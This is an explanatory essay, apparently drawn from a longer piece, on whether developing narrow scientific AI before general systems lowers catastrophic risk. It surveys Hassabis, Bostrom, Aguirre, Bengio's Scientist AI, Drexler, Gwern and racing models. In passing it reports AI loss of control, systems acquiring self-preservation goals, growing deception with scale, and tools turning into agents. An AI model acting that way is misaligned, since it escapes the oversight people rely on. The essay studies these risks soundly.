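# Narrow scientific AI first, or rapid general-purpose release: does the order of development reduce risk?

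## The proposal to build scientific tools first and general systems later

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system does one job, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein, while a general-purpose system can do many, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, the largest developers have competed to build general-purpose systems and get them to the public quickly.

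Some AI researchers think developers should have spent longer on narrow tools for science and medicine, while work on general systems went ahead slowly and stayed in the laboratory until late. Demis Hassabis is the best known of them. He co-founded DeepMind, which Google later bought, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a narrow system that predicts protein shapes. It is hard to settle whether this order would have made a catastrophe less likely, or still could, because nobody can rerun the last ten years that way. But people can look for evidence on each part of the proposal.

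### Narrow AI, general-purpose AI and agents

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, and each chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that helps determine what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment takes months or years. When *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) presented the second version of AlphaFold, experimenters had worked out around 100,000 shapes, while billions of protein sequences were known.

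AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its sequence of amino acids and the sequences of related proteins. The related sequences help because amino acids that tend to change together during evolution are probably close to each other in the folded protein. One part of the network compares the sequences and builds a table of relations between every pair of amino acids. Another part turns the table into positions in space, and the network then feeds its output back through the same steps to refine it. The network produces the coordinates of every atom heavier than hydrogen, along with a score for each amino acid that estimates the prediction's reliability there. In a blind test in 2020, on structures that experimenters had solved but not yet published, AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best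 method.

This design also explains why AlphaFold can do so little else. It accepts sequences and returns coordinates and scores, with no way to enter a question or an instruction. Its developers trained it on known protein structures and its own more confident earlier predictions, mainly correcting errors in atom positions, so the training did not teach it English or how to plan. A biologist, rather than AlphaFold, reads the results and acts on them. DeepMind ran the system on the roughly 200 million proteins known to science and put the predictions in a free database. Fortune (2026) reports that over 3 million researchers use AlphaFold.

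General-purpose systems get their breadth from their training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that developers first expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which gives it a broad base of information, and then train it further to make it useful. The report defines general-purpose AI by its ability to perform a variety of tasks, and narrow AI as "designed to perform only one specific task or a few very similar tasks".

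The line between narrow and general-purpose AI is less clear than those definitions suggest. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, the successor to the 2021 system, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of protein structure to related problems, such as predicting how proteins interact or where a small molecule will bind. Those problems all concern molecules, and neither system can write an email, so it seems reasonable to keep calling both of them narrow. Still, anyone writing a rule that permits one kind of AI and holds back the other would have to decide cases like this.

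An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as a system that makes plans, copes with uncertain outcomes along the way, and interacts with its surroundings, for example by creating files, acting on the web or delegating work to other agents. Developers usually build one by giving a general-purpose model software that provides a memory, a web browser and the use of a computer. An agent may keep working for as long as its goal requires, whereas AlphaFold stops after answering one query.

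### Order and speed, building and releasing

Sequence is the order in which developers build or release different kinds of AI, and pace is how fast capabilities advance or reach the public. One can change without the other. A government could halve the speed of all AI research without changing the order, and a company could release its narrow tools first and follow them with a chatbot a month later. Hassabis wants both a different order and much more time. If the world he wants turned out safer, the extra time might be the only reason, so evidence about the effect of delay is not necessarily evidence about the effect of order.

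Development is also different from deployment. A developer can finish a system and keep it from the public, as several laboratories more or less did before ChatGPT. It can also use the system inside the company, which Bengio and colleagues call internal deployment. They point out that outsiders know especially little about systems used this way. Delaying release keeps a dangerous tool away from most people who would misuse it, but does much less about a system that goes wrong on the developer's own computers. Slower development would address that danger too, but it requires far more of the developer, who has to leave the system unbuilt.

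Three kinds of catastrophe are at issue. The first is misuse, in which a person or state uses AI to do very great harm, for instance with a biological weapon. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems begin to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The third is disruption, in which AI changes work and institutions faster than societies can adapt.

### What Hassabis would have done

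Hassabis has urged caution in public for years. Soon after ChatGPT's launch, Time quoted him as saying "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", a reference to an old Facebook motto. In an August 2025 interview with the Guardian, he said he would have liked to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and use it for purposes such as curing cancer (Crouse, 2025, *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*).

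The fullest account dates from April 2026, when the video journalist Cleo Abram interviewed Hassabis in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*. She read him his Guardian remark ("done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that") and asked what the change of course had gained and lost. Hassabis's goal has always been artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that is good at everything people can do with their minds. In his ideal world, the best scientists would have worked together on the last stages of building it and made sure they understood each step, in an effort like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run jointly. This "might take a lot longer, maybe a decade", or even two, which he thought sensible given the stakes.

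Specialised systems like AlphaFold would have supplied benefits in the meantime, and he mentioned cures for cancer, new energy sources and new materials. He was happy for these systems to use general algorithms from the AGI work, as long as the systems themselves stayed narrow. His plan therefore runs the two lines of work in parallel, rather than postponing general AI until the narrow tools are done. General AI would move slowly, and the public would mostly see products of the narrow work. This is milder than the proposals to ban general systems outright. It also differs from the 2026 campaign for a slowdown, which is aimed at companies already in a race.

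Hassabis told Abram that events went differently because language turned out to be easier than he and his colleagues had expected. They had thought they would need one, two or three more breakthroughs, but the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers invented, was nearly enough with some reinforcement learning (training by reward) added. Several laboratories had such systems, and according to Crouse, Hassabis said they had held them back because of flaws such as the tendency to make things up. OpenAI released its own, and Google reacted by putting Hassabis in charge of all its AI, including consumer products.

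### What he grants to the faster path

Hassabis sees benefits as well as losses in the result. Competition has made progress very fast, so the good uses of AI arrive sooner, along with everything else. His aims of developing AI carefully and delivering its benefits early conflict here, because a patient waiting for a cure has no reason to prefer the careful approach unless narrow tools would have found the cure just as soon.

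He also sees a benefit in the public using the technology. In the interview with Abram, he estimated that the systems available to ordinary people are perhaps three to six months behind those inside the laboratories. People learn from experience what AI can and cannot do, which he thinks helps society get used to an enormous change. If AI had stayed in the laboratory for a long time, nearly everyone would have had to form an opinion about it from other people's descriptions.

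Apart from the order of development, Hassabis thinks it is probably better for people to meet AI in increments than to have no AGI one day and AGI the next, which would be "a shock to the system". This danger is one form of what researchers call a capability overhang, in which an ability already exists but nobody outside the lab has used it, so it could arrive all at once. Ten or twenty years of closed work could create a very large overhang. He acknowledged that the rollout could have gone in many other ways, and a joint project might have released its systems gradually.

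Hassabis also said that you "can't really fully understand your systems" until millions of people have put them under stress, however good the in-house tests are. Users try things that no test team would think of, and developers use the problems that come up to build a sturdier system next time. In the Guardian interview, he said that nobody, including OpenAI, had foreseen how much use people would find for chatbots. He concluded, in words Crouse quotes, that "you can be a bit too close to your own technology".

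Two of these concessions, gradual exposure and mass testing, suggest that early release may itself lower some risks, so the choice is not simply between a safe slow path and a profitable fast one. Hassabis sets against them a "ferocious commercial pressure race" and the rivalry between the United States and China. He concludes that there are positives and negatives but does not say how much weight each deserves. He ran one of the main competitors at the time, which gives him an unusually good view of these pressures. He also has some reason to like the alternative he prefers, because it would have kept his own laboratory's kind of work at the centre.

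He does not seem to expect the extra decades any more. On a podcast covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he said there was a "very good chance" of AGI within five years. In June 2026, at an event co-hosted by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and asked for "smart regulation" that could keep up. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he stepped down as chief executive in August to become Google DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that grew out of AlphaFold. In messages accompanying the announcement, Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for "the big picture", and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that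 the company had to "accelerate all this work".

### Five claims inside the proposal

Hassabis tells this as a story about how things might have gone, not as an argument. Getting from the story to the conclusion that the world would be safer requires something like the following five claims.

1. Developers can keep narrow and general AI apart. Ideas certainly move between them. Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold partly by hiding pieces of protein sequences and having the network fill them in, a method from language models. In the other direction, Hassabis told Abram that general models such as Google's Gemini need search techniques from AlphaZero, his laboratory's game-playing system. He also discussed AlphaTensor, which looks for faster ways to multiply matrices. Nearly all the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, so a tool that narrow could make every general system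 cheaper to train. None of this turns AlphaFold into a chatbot. But a decade of generous spending on narrow tools might bring general AI closer, and then the order would be harder to hold.

2. Narrow tools are less dangerous. For loss of control this looks right almost by definition, since AlphaFold pursues no goals in the world and takes no actions there. Misuse is another matter. Hassabis himself speaks of "dual-purpose technologies" and fears that people will turn tools for curing disease to harmful ends. Someone who already knows what harm they want to do may need only one very good specialised tool.

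3. Narrow tools would deliver most of the benefit. AlphaFold is the best case for this, and even there the medicines are still to come. In April 2026 Hassabis said that scientists were using it mostly for basic biology, with some drugs in clinical trials. A drug takes about ten years to develop, only around one in ten gets through all the trials, and a protein's structure is a small part of the work. Isomorphic Labs is trying to build tools for the other parts and had 18 or 19 drug programmes under way. If the claim is false, the slow order might still reduce risk, but people would pay for it in lost treatments, and support for it would be hard to keep up over twenty years.

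4. Developers would use the time gained to make general AI safer. Hassabis calls it an "incredibly hard technical challenge" to ensure that capable agents keep to the goals people give them, and he wants far more research on it. More years would help if researchers could make progress without the systems they are worried about. His point about mass testing suggests that some faults show up only in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may choose measures that fail or do harm, and those who wait for conclusive evidence leave society exposed. Delay eases the dilemma only if evidence keeps coming in while everyone waits.

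5. Rivals would not fill the gap. In the CERN version there are hardly any rivals, because the best scientists are all inside the project. The actual position before ChatGPT was that several laboratories had comparable systems and any of them could end the restraint of the others by releasing one, as OpenAI did. A joint project would have needed some way to stop that, and to go on stopping it for ten or twenty years, while the systems it was holding back proved easier to build than its own members had predicted.

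## Arguments about whether powerful AI can stay narrow

Developers can keep narrow and general AI apart only if narrow systems are useful enough that people will accept them in place of general ones, and if the people who build them leave them narrow. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued about this since well before ChatGPT, mostly by reasoning about how such systems work and who would want them. Such reasoning can show that a design is possible or that people would have a motive to abandon it, but not how likely they are to do so.

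### Protective technologies before dangerous ones

The oldest of these arguments concerns technology in general. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means delaying harmful technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones. He assumes that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive even if they cannot stop any of them permanently. For example, a vaccine factory that can switch to a new disease within weeks is far more useful if it opens before someone engineers a virus than if it opens ten years afterwards.

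Bostrom ranks technologies by the harm they do, regardless of how broad they are. Under his ranking, a narrow system for designing toxins would come late, while a general system that repaired security flaws might come early. So his principle supports Hassabis's order only if narrow systems are generally protective or harmless, which has to be argued separately.

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues refined the idea in their 2022 paper *Differential Technology Development*. Besides technologies that increase risk and technologies that reduce it, they consider substitutes, which provide the same benefit as a risky technology with less danger. For example, a wind turbine is a substitute for a coal power station, while a chimney filter reduces the harm the station does. Hassabis seems to want narrow scientific AI to be a substitute for general AI. If AlphaFold and its successors can provide cures,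 people have less reason to hurry towards a general system that might also provide them.

Narrow scientific AI would reduce demand for general AI only for the tasks it can do, and the companies building general AI want much more than cures. The physicist Anthony Aguirre says in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that they are seeking a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual output, which they would capture by automating human labour. He thinks AI tools could deliver the scientific benefits without AGI. Even if he is right, most of the commercial demand for general AI would remain, because a protein model cannot do other work such as accounting.

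Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, emphasised acceleration more in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He wants people to push ahead with technologies that favour defence over attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software, and he is wary of letting one authority decide what everyone else may build. For AI, this means quickly building tools for vaccine design and bug-finding. The approach would work even if general systems were not slowed down, as long as defenders benefit more from the tools than attackers do. A program that finds security flaws helps both sides, and defenders benefit more only if they find a flaw first and persuade everyone to install the fix.

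Under any of these versions, someone has to judge in advance which technologies are dangerous. They would probably judge AlphaTensor to be harmless mathematics, but it might bring general AI closer.

### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre is more specific about what should wait. He thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), and he suggests reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence". A Go program can beat every human without help but lacks generality, while an ordinary chatbot can discuss almost any topic but lacks autonomy because it responds only when prompted. Writing in March 2025, he thought only humans combined all three at a high level.

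His reasoning starts from predictability. A chess program may make a move that nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess. A general system may surprise people with new kinds of abilities. GPT-4's developers, for example, trained it to produce text, and it acquired abilities that they had neither intended nor expected. Autonomy makes this worse because no person checks a surprising output before it takes effect, and high intelligence makes the effects harder to stop. People can still cope with a system that lacks any one of these three properties, because they know what a narrow system will do, can approve each action of a system that isn't autonomous, and can outwit one that isn't highly intelligent.

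Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, describe the practical value of predictability in policing. Anyone who builds a narrow tool, such as a face matcher, has to decide first what counts as a right answer, and can then measure how often the tool is wrong and for which groups of people. A general-purpose model writes open-ended text, which has no agreed standard of success. Relins and Birks do not claim that narrow tools are therefore safe. They acknowledge that some have a poor record in criminal justice, but argue that people could find the faults in those tools.

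Aguirre proposes that governments cap the computation used to train and run AI. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm even if no one proved negligence. More limited systems would get a legal safe harbour. What he calls Tool AI could be very capable as long as people's control over it kept pace with its abilities. His proposal also concerns the order of development, because he leaves open the possibility of building more independent systems later, once humanity has the science and institutions to do it safely.

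It is not clear that anyone can keep the three properties separate. Aguirre himself remarks that general systems have behaved like tools largely because they were not competent enough for people to trust them with complex actions. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time, it will complete a 20-step job with no errors about half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). At 90% per step it would complete 12% of such jobs, and at 99.9% it would complete 98%. A general assistant can therefore become autonomous largely through more reliable individual steps, without a redesign, and the developer has to limit the extra autonomy deliberately.

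Caps on computation have a similar weakness, because computation is only a proxy for ability. Aguirre notes that better algorithms and data can reduce the computation a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. A fixed cap would therefore allow more capable systems every year.

### A general system that does not act

Yoshua Bengio, the first author of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, would remove agency from AI but keep its generality and intelligence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals in it.

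It has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to work out how probable an answer is. The standard rule for this comes from Bayesian statistics:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The system averages the predictions of all the theories, weighting each theory by its probability. Suppose the data leave two theories of a disease, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a drug would work with probability 0.9 if the first is true and 0.2 if the second is. The system should put the drug's chance of working at 0.69. A system that adopted only the more likely theory would report 0.9, and a doctor would trust the drug too much. No computer can run through every possible theory, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the average.

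Scientist AI's training is supposed to keep it from becoming an agent. Current systems learn by imitating people and earning rewards, and Bengio and colleagues think either method can give a system unwanted goals, including self-preservation. Scientist AI would instead learn to give the correct probability, a target that does not depend on the system's effects on the world. Users could also ask about an imaginary world in which the system does not exist, so that it could not, for example, make an election prediction more accurate by publishing a forecast that swayed voters. Because the training target has a single best solution, Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make the system safer as well as more accurate. They contrast this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception when trained with more computing power.

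Scientists could use such a system to compare hypotheses and choose the most informative experiments. It could also monitor an agent, estimating the probability that a proposed action would do harm and blocking the action if that probability exceeds a limit people have set.

Scientist AI fits poorly with the argument for building narrow AI first, because its developers would have to build a very capable general system to get a safe one. Bengio and colleagues mention narrowing as a further precaution, in which a developer restricts a system's knowledge to one domain, limits what it can do, or lets it plan only a short way ahead. A developer could also distil a general system into narrow ones by training a small model on a large model's answers about a single subject. That might be a good way to make narrow tools, but the general system would come first.

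Bengio and colleagues also concede that someone could easily undo the design. A user could ask how to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, tell the system what happened, and ask again. The loop would then pursue the goal, although the model inside it only answers questions. They rely on guardrails, security and law to prevent this. Their design is therefore meant to prevent accidental loss of control, while the risk of misuse depends heavily on who has access. Their argument supports the idea that intelligence can exist without agency. But Scientist AI was still a research plan when they published it, so it remains an open question whether such a system could match agents at a similar cost.

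### General ability from many bounded services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, asks in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) how general ability could come from a large collection of limited systems. He calls this arrangement Comprehensive AI Services. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* summarizes his question as "what if future AI looks a lot like current AI, but better?"

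Drexler's main example is translation, a task that ends once the system has produced the translated text. To translate well, a system might need deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but it would use this knowledge only to translate. Drexler argues that improving such a system makes it stick to its task more closely, because its developers want good translations at low cost and any computation spent on other things is waste. It would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". If he is right, a system can be narrow in the task it performs even if it draws on knowledge of nearly every subject.

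The collection becomes general because one of its services is making new services. Someone describes what they need, and separate systems interpret the request, suggest a design, build it, test it and monitor the result. Whenever a new kind of job comes up, this process produces another bounded product, so the collection can eventually do everything even though no single service can. AI research also consists of tasks, so services could automate more and more of it, and AI could improve very fast without any single system rewriting itself. Because the learning takes place during development, each released product can stay fixed, and people then use the same version that testers examined.

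Drexler argues that these services together would not behave like a single agent. A customer can take the same question to a competing service, or have one system criticise another's proposals. Two services that work as fixed functions, always giving the same output for the same input, cannot negotiate with each other or adjust their behaviour to suit a shared plan.

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, nevertheless list the possibility that a system of tools acquires the properties of an agent even if every component is specialised. For example, one service could write a plan, another carry out the next step, a third record what happened and a fourth revise the plan. Each service would stop after finishing its small job, but the system would keep pursuing its goal for as long as someone left it running. Drexler himself writes that there is "no bright line" between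 safe services and unsafe agents. He thinks that somebody will probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it, since the available services would include building them.

If he is right about services, nobody would need a general agent to get general abilities, which is encouraging. It is less encouraging for Hassabis's order, because if enough narrow tools amount to general ability, ten or twenty years spent perfecting them would also be spent making the parts of a general system.

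Drexler also made a more practical prediction, which has held up poorly. He thought it implausible that training one undifferentiated system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving, and he expected developers to keep combining specialised components. A single large language model can now converse, translate and write software. Relins and Birks point out that the only added expense of a new application is then writing a prompt, whereas a narrow tool needs labelled data, an established method and specialist engineers. They count this expense as an advantage of narrow AI, because it kept deployment slow enough for regulators and auditors to keep up. The same expense also gives companies that want to deploy quickly a good reason to use a general model.

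### Why people turn tools into agents

The dispute about tools and agents goes back to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation that studied the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his critique. Karnofsky thought the institute had neglected the obvious possibility that advanced AI could work as a tool rather than an agent. He gave the example of Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one, leaving the user free to take it or ignore it. The program has no goal that deceiving the user would serve.

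Karnofsky distinguished tool AI from agent AI by what each does with its calculations. Both first calculate which action would do best by some measure. A tool then summarises the result for a person, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so he thought they could build even AGI as a tool, and he expected it to take that form by default. The proposal is attractive because the change is so small, but that also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent.

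Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that people would turn tool AIs into agents, and he gave two reasons. The first is economic. People ask for directions because they want to get somewhere, and having a person approve every action slows them down. If the person accounts for half the time a task takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. The person's share also grows as the machine improves. Say a job takes nine hours of analysis and one hour of human checking. If AI cuts the analysis to six minutes, the checking becomes about 91% of the total, so removing it is the obvious way for a manager to save more time.

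People may also stop improving the results. Gwern tells the history of "advanced chess", in which players work together with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program suggested moves and the human picked among them. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by the human's own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Once human checking makes the results worse, a rule that keeps a person in the loop lowers quality as well as slowing the work.

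Gwern's second reason is that agents become more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so given enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, it should do at least as well as any tool, and better where acting does help. It can also look for the data it most needs, while a tool has to use the data it is given. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned to play like a professional from records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

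In this second argument, Gwern uses "action" very broadly, to include a network's choice of which parts of its input to focus on and a training program's choice of examples. AlphaFold makes the first kind of choice but is not an agent in the sense that worries people. AlphaGo played against itself on a simulated board. So developers can apparently get much of the benefit while confining the choices to training. The argument is stronger where there is no good simulator. Finding out whether a drug works requires an experiment, and a system that directs its own experiments may learn faster than one that waits for other people's data. Much of the science for which Hassabis wanted narrow tools also depends on experiments that can't be simulated well.

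The short essay *Tools want to become agents* describes how a planning tool could end up acting as an agent. Suppose someone asks the tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they own. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most powerful of them, so the best plan may be to let the AI do the work. This can happen without any deception if the tool is good at planning and its owner takes the advice.

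Drexler accepts that competition will push people to hand over fast, tactical decisions to AI. He expects much less pressure to hand over strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people have time to judge the AI's advice. He and Gwern therefore disagree partly about how many valuable decisions are fast, tactical ones. Gwern allows that regulation or the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist.

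So far the companies have behaved much as he predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the companies' work on agents to business sense and user demand. The supplement also makes the less familiar claim that systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them on harder problems, whether or not anyone intends it. If so, a developer who only wanted a better tool might get something more like an agent. The commercial record is good evidence that the incentive to build agents exists. But it comes from companies racing one another in an open market, whereas Hassabis imagined one joint project with no need to sell anything. Neither Gwern's argument nor the commercial record can settle how strong the pull towards agents would be in such a project.

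### Four systems near the boundary

Aguirre lists AlphaFold as narrow AI. Like Google Maps, it displays a result for a person, and it fits Drexler's description of a bounded service. If all useful systems were like AlphaFold, the first claim would be easy to defend.

A genome language model is harder to classify. It learns by predicting the next letter in a stretch of DNA, much as a chatbot's model learns by predicting the next word. Aguirre disagrees with people who call chatbots narrow because they are trained on one task. Predicting text well, he argues, takes so many different abilities that the result is surprisingly general. The same may be true of predicting DNA, since a model that does it well can also help to judge whether a mutation is harmful, recognise genes or write new sequences. Such a model is rather general within biology but useless outside it. It is acceptable by Aguirre's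 criterion because it is confined to its field and has no autonomy. Someone who follows Bostrom would ask instead whether it could help design a dangerous virus, and might well put it on the slow track. The two principles can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same system, even though people cite both in favour of building safer AI first.

Coding assistants show how a system can stop being just a tool without learning anything new about its subject. In March 2025 Aguirre gave "advanced coding assistants" as an example of Tool AI. An assistant that suggests the next few lines does look like a tool, since the programmer reads them and decides whether to use them. If the company then lets it edit the files, run the program and fix whatever fails, it has replaced Karnofsky's "summarise" with "execute", even though the assistant knows no more about programming than before. Restricting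 an assistant to software is also less limiting than it sounds, because software runs banks, laboratories and other AI systems. The underlying model is usually a general one too, which a rule based on the product's label would miss. Relins and Birks warn that a tailored product can look narrow and purpose-built while keeping all the properties of the general model inside it.

The last case is a general model that uses narrow tools. A researcher asks it for a molecule that blocks some protein. The model makes a plan, sends sequences to AlphaFold, passes the candidates to another program that predicts toxicity, and orders the best one from a supplier. AlphaFold is unchanged and would still pass any test of narrowness, but the combination can have all three of Aguirre's properties. A regulator could try to control the connection, for example by requiring a person to approve each order, but would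 then face the pressures Gwern describes. The case also matters for the order of development, because a general system released late could use, from its first day, everything that years of work on specialised science had produced.

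## Mathematical models of delay, learning and racing

Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of several parts of the problem, including how rivalry affects the care developers take, how fast to adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful, and how long to wait for safety research. Because some of the inputs are unknown, such as the chance of catastrophe in a given year, the models are useful for identifying which quantities affect the results and in which direction, but not for forecasting. Almost all of them include only one kind of AI, so they are more relevant to the pace of development than to its order.

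### Racing and safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) presents the best-known race model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

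A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how able anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

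s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n), and the risk of disaster is 1 − µ / (e × n)

If µ is at least e × n, every team takes full precautions. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

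| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both increase the risk in this model, which is a reason to favour something like the joint project Hassabis described. But when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took chances. Knowledge of capabilities can also increase the risk, because a team that knows it is weak can compensate by cutting safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to do the same.

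The value of µ depends on the kind of technology. When µ is high, ability decides the race and a team gains little by being careless. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little about µ, but suggested favouring lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Narrow scientific AI may be one of these. For example, skipping safety precautions would hardly have helped anyone win the protein-prediction contest in which AlphaFold did so well. But if the race for general AI is still going on, funding more such contests does not change µ in that race.

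Later researchers let the teams respond to each other as the race went on. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams choose between safe and unsafe development in every round, and unsafe development is faster but may be found out. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a similar game with real people. Unsafe moves brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but built up a private risk capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. Players' attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind also led them to play unsafely. Playing a game differs greatly from running an AI company, but the results suggest that warning developers about the danger may not be enough to slow them down.

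### How much one developer's restraint achieves

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no calendar in it, so it can't show what a delay does. The economist Li Gan supplies one. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows three laboratories from the point at which AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. The danger per month is:

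hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the AI's capability and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger from systems of that capability simply existing, which adds up month by month. The term k(F) × speed is the danger of moving to new systems whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both. A slower laboratory therefore reaches each level of capability with more knowledge, but also spends more months at that level. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only add danger.

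Gan then asks how much an extra month of development must reduce the total hazard before developers will accept the delay. If one rule binds all three laboratories, the threshold is 0.25% a month, which is their discount rate. A laboratory deciding for itself requires a reduction of 8.3%, because it counts only a third of the danger its speed creates and would weaken its market position by waiting. In the main scenario, racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while laboratories under the common rule take 69 months with a 6% chance.

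The 75% is an input to the model. Gan took it and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the market contest so that the laboratories would race at that speed. If the model starts from 25% instead, the common rule reduces the risk to about 4%.

Comparing a slowdown by one laboratory with a slowdown by all three is more useful. If a single laboratory slows to the coordinated pace, its two rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This is about 27% of the reduction achieved when all three follow the common rule. If all three are instead required to raise safety spending from 5% to 25% of computing power, with no limit on speed, they also race harder, and the risk falls only to 54%.

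Gan finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if each published every capability finding at once, since none could then get ahead. This is compatible with the earlier result that information is dangerous, because that result concerns knowing how strong a rival is rather than having its findings. Real publication is late and incomplete, and it also reaches foreign rivals. Gan also mentions a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace. Secrecy might therefore undermine an agreement to slow down, even though it makes Armstrong and colleagues' one-off race safer.

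### Learning while waiting and learning from use

Racing gives developers a reason to go faster than they should. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) argue that the right speed depends on what society learns over time. They model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that switched will be unable to go back.

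Society starts with a probability µ that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives at a rate λ per year, so every year without one makes the technology look safer:

change in µ per year = −λ × µ × (1 − µ)

Suppose µ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year. After 20 years without a disaster µ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A sector should switch once

extra output now > µ × λ × η × (long-run loss if the sector is stuck with the technology)

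where η is the chance that it can't switch back. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage therefore go first, and the others follow as µ falls. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, which uses these values and a 50% chance of being stuck, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60.

In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly. The damage is assumed to grow with the technology's power, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future so rich that a few years' delay matters less by comparison.

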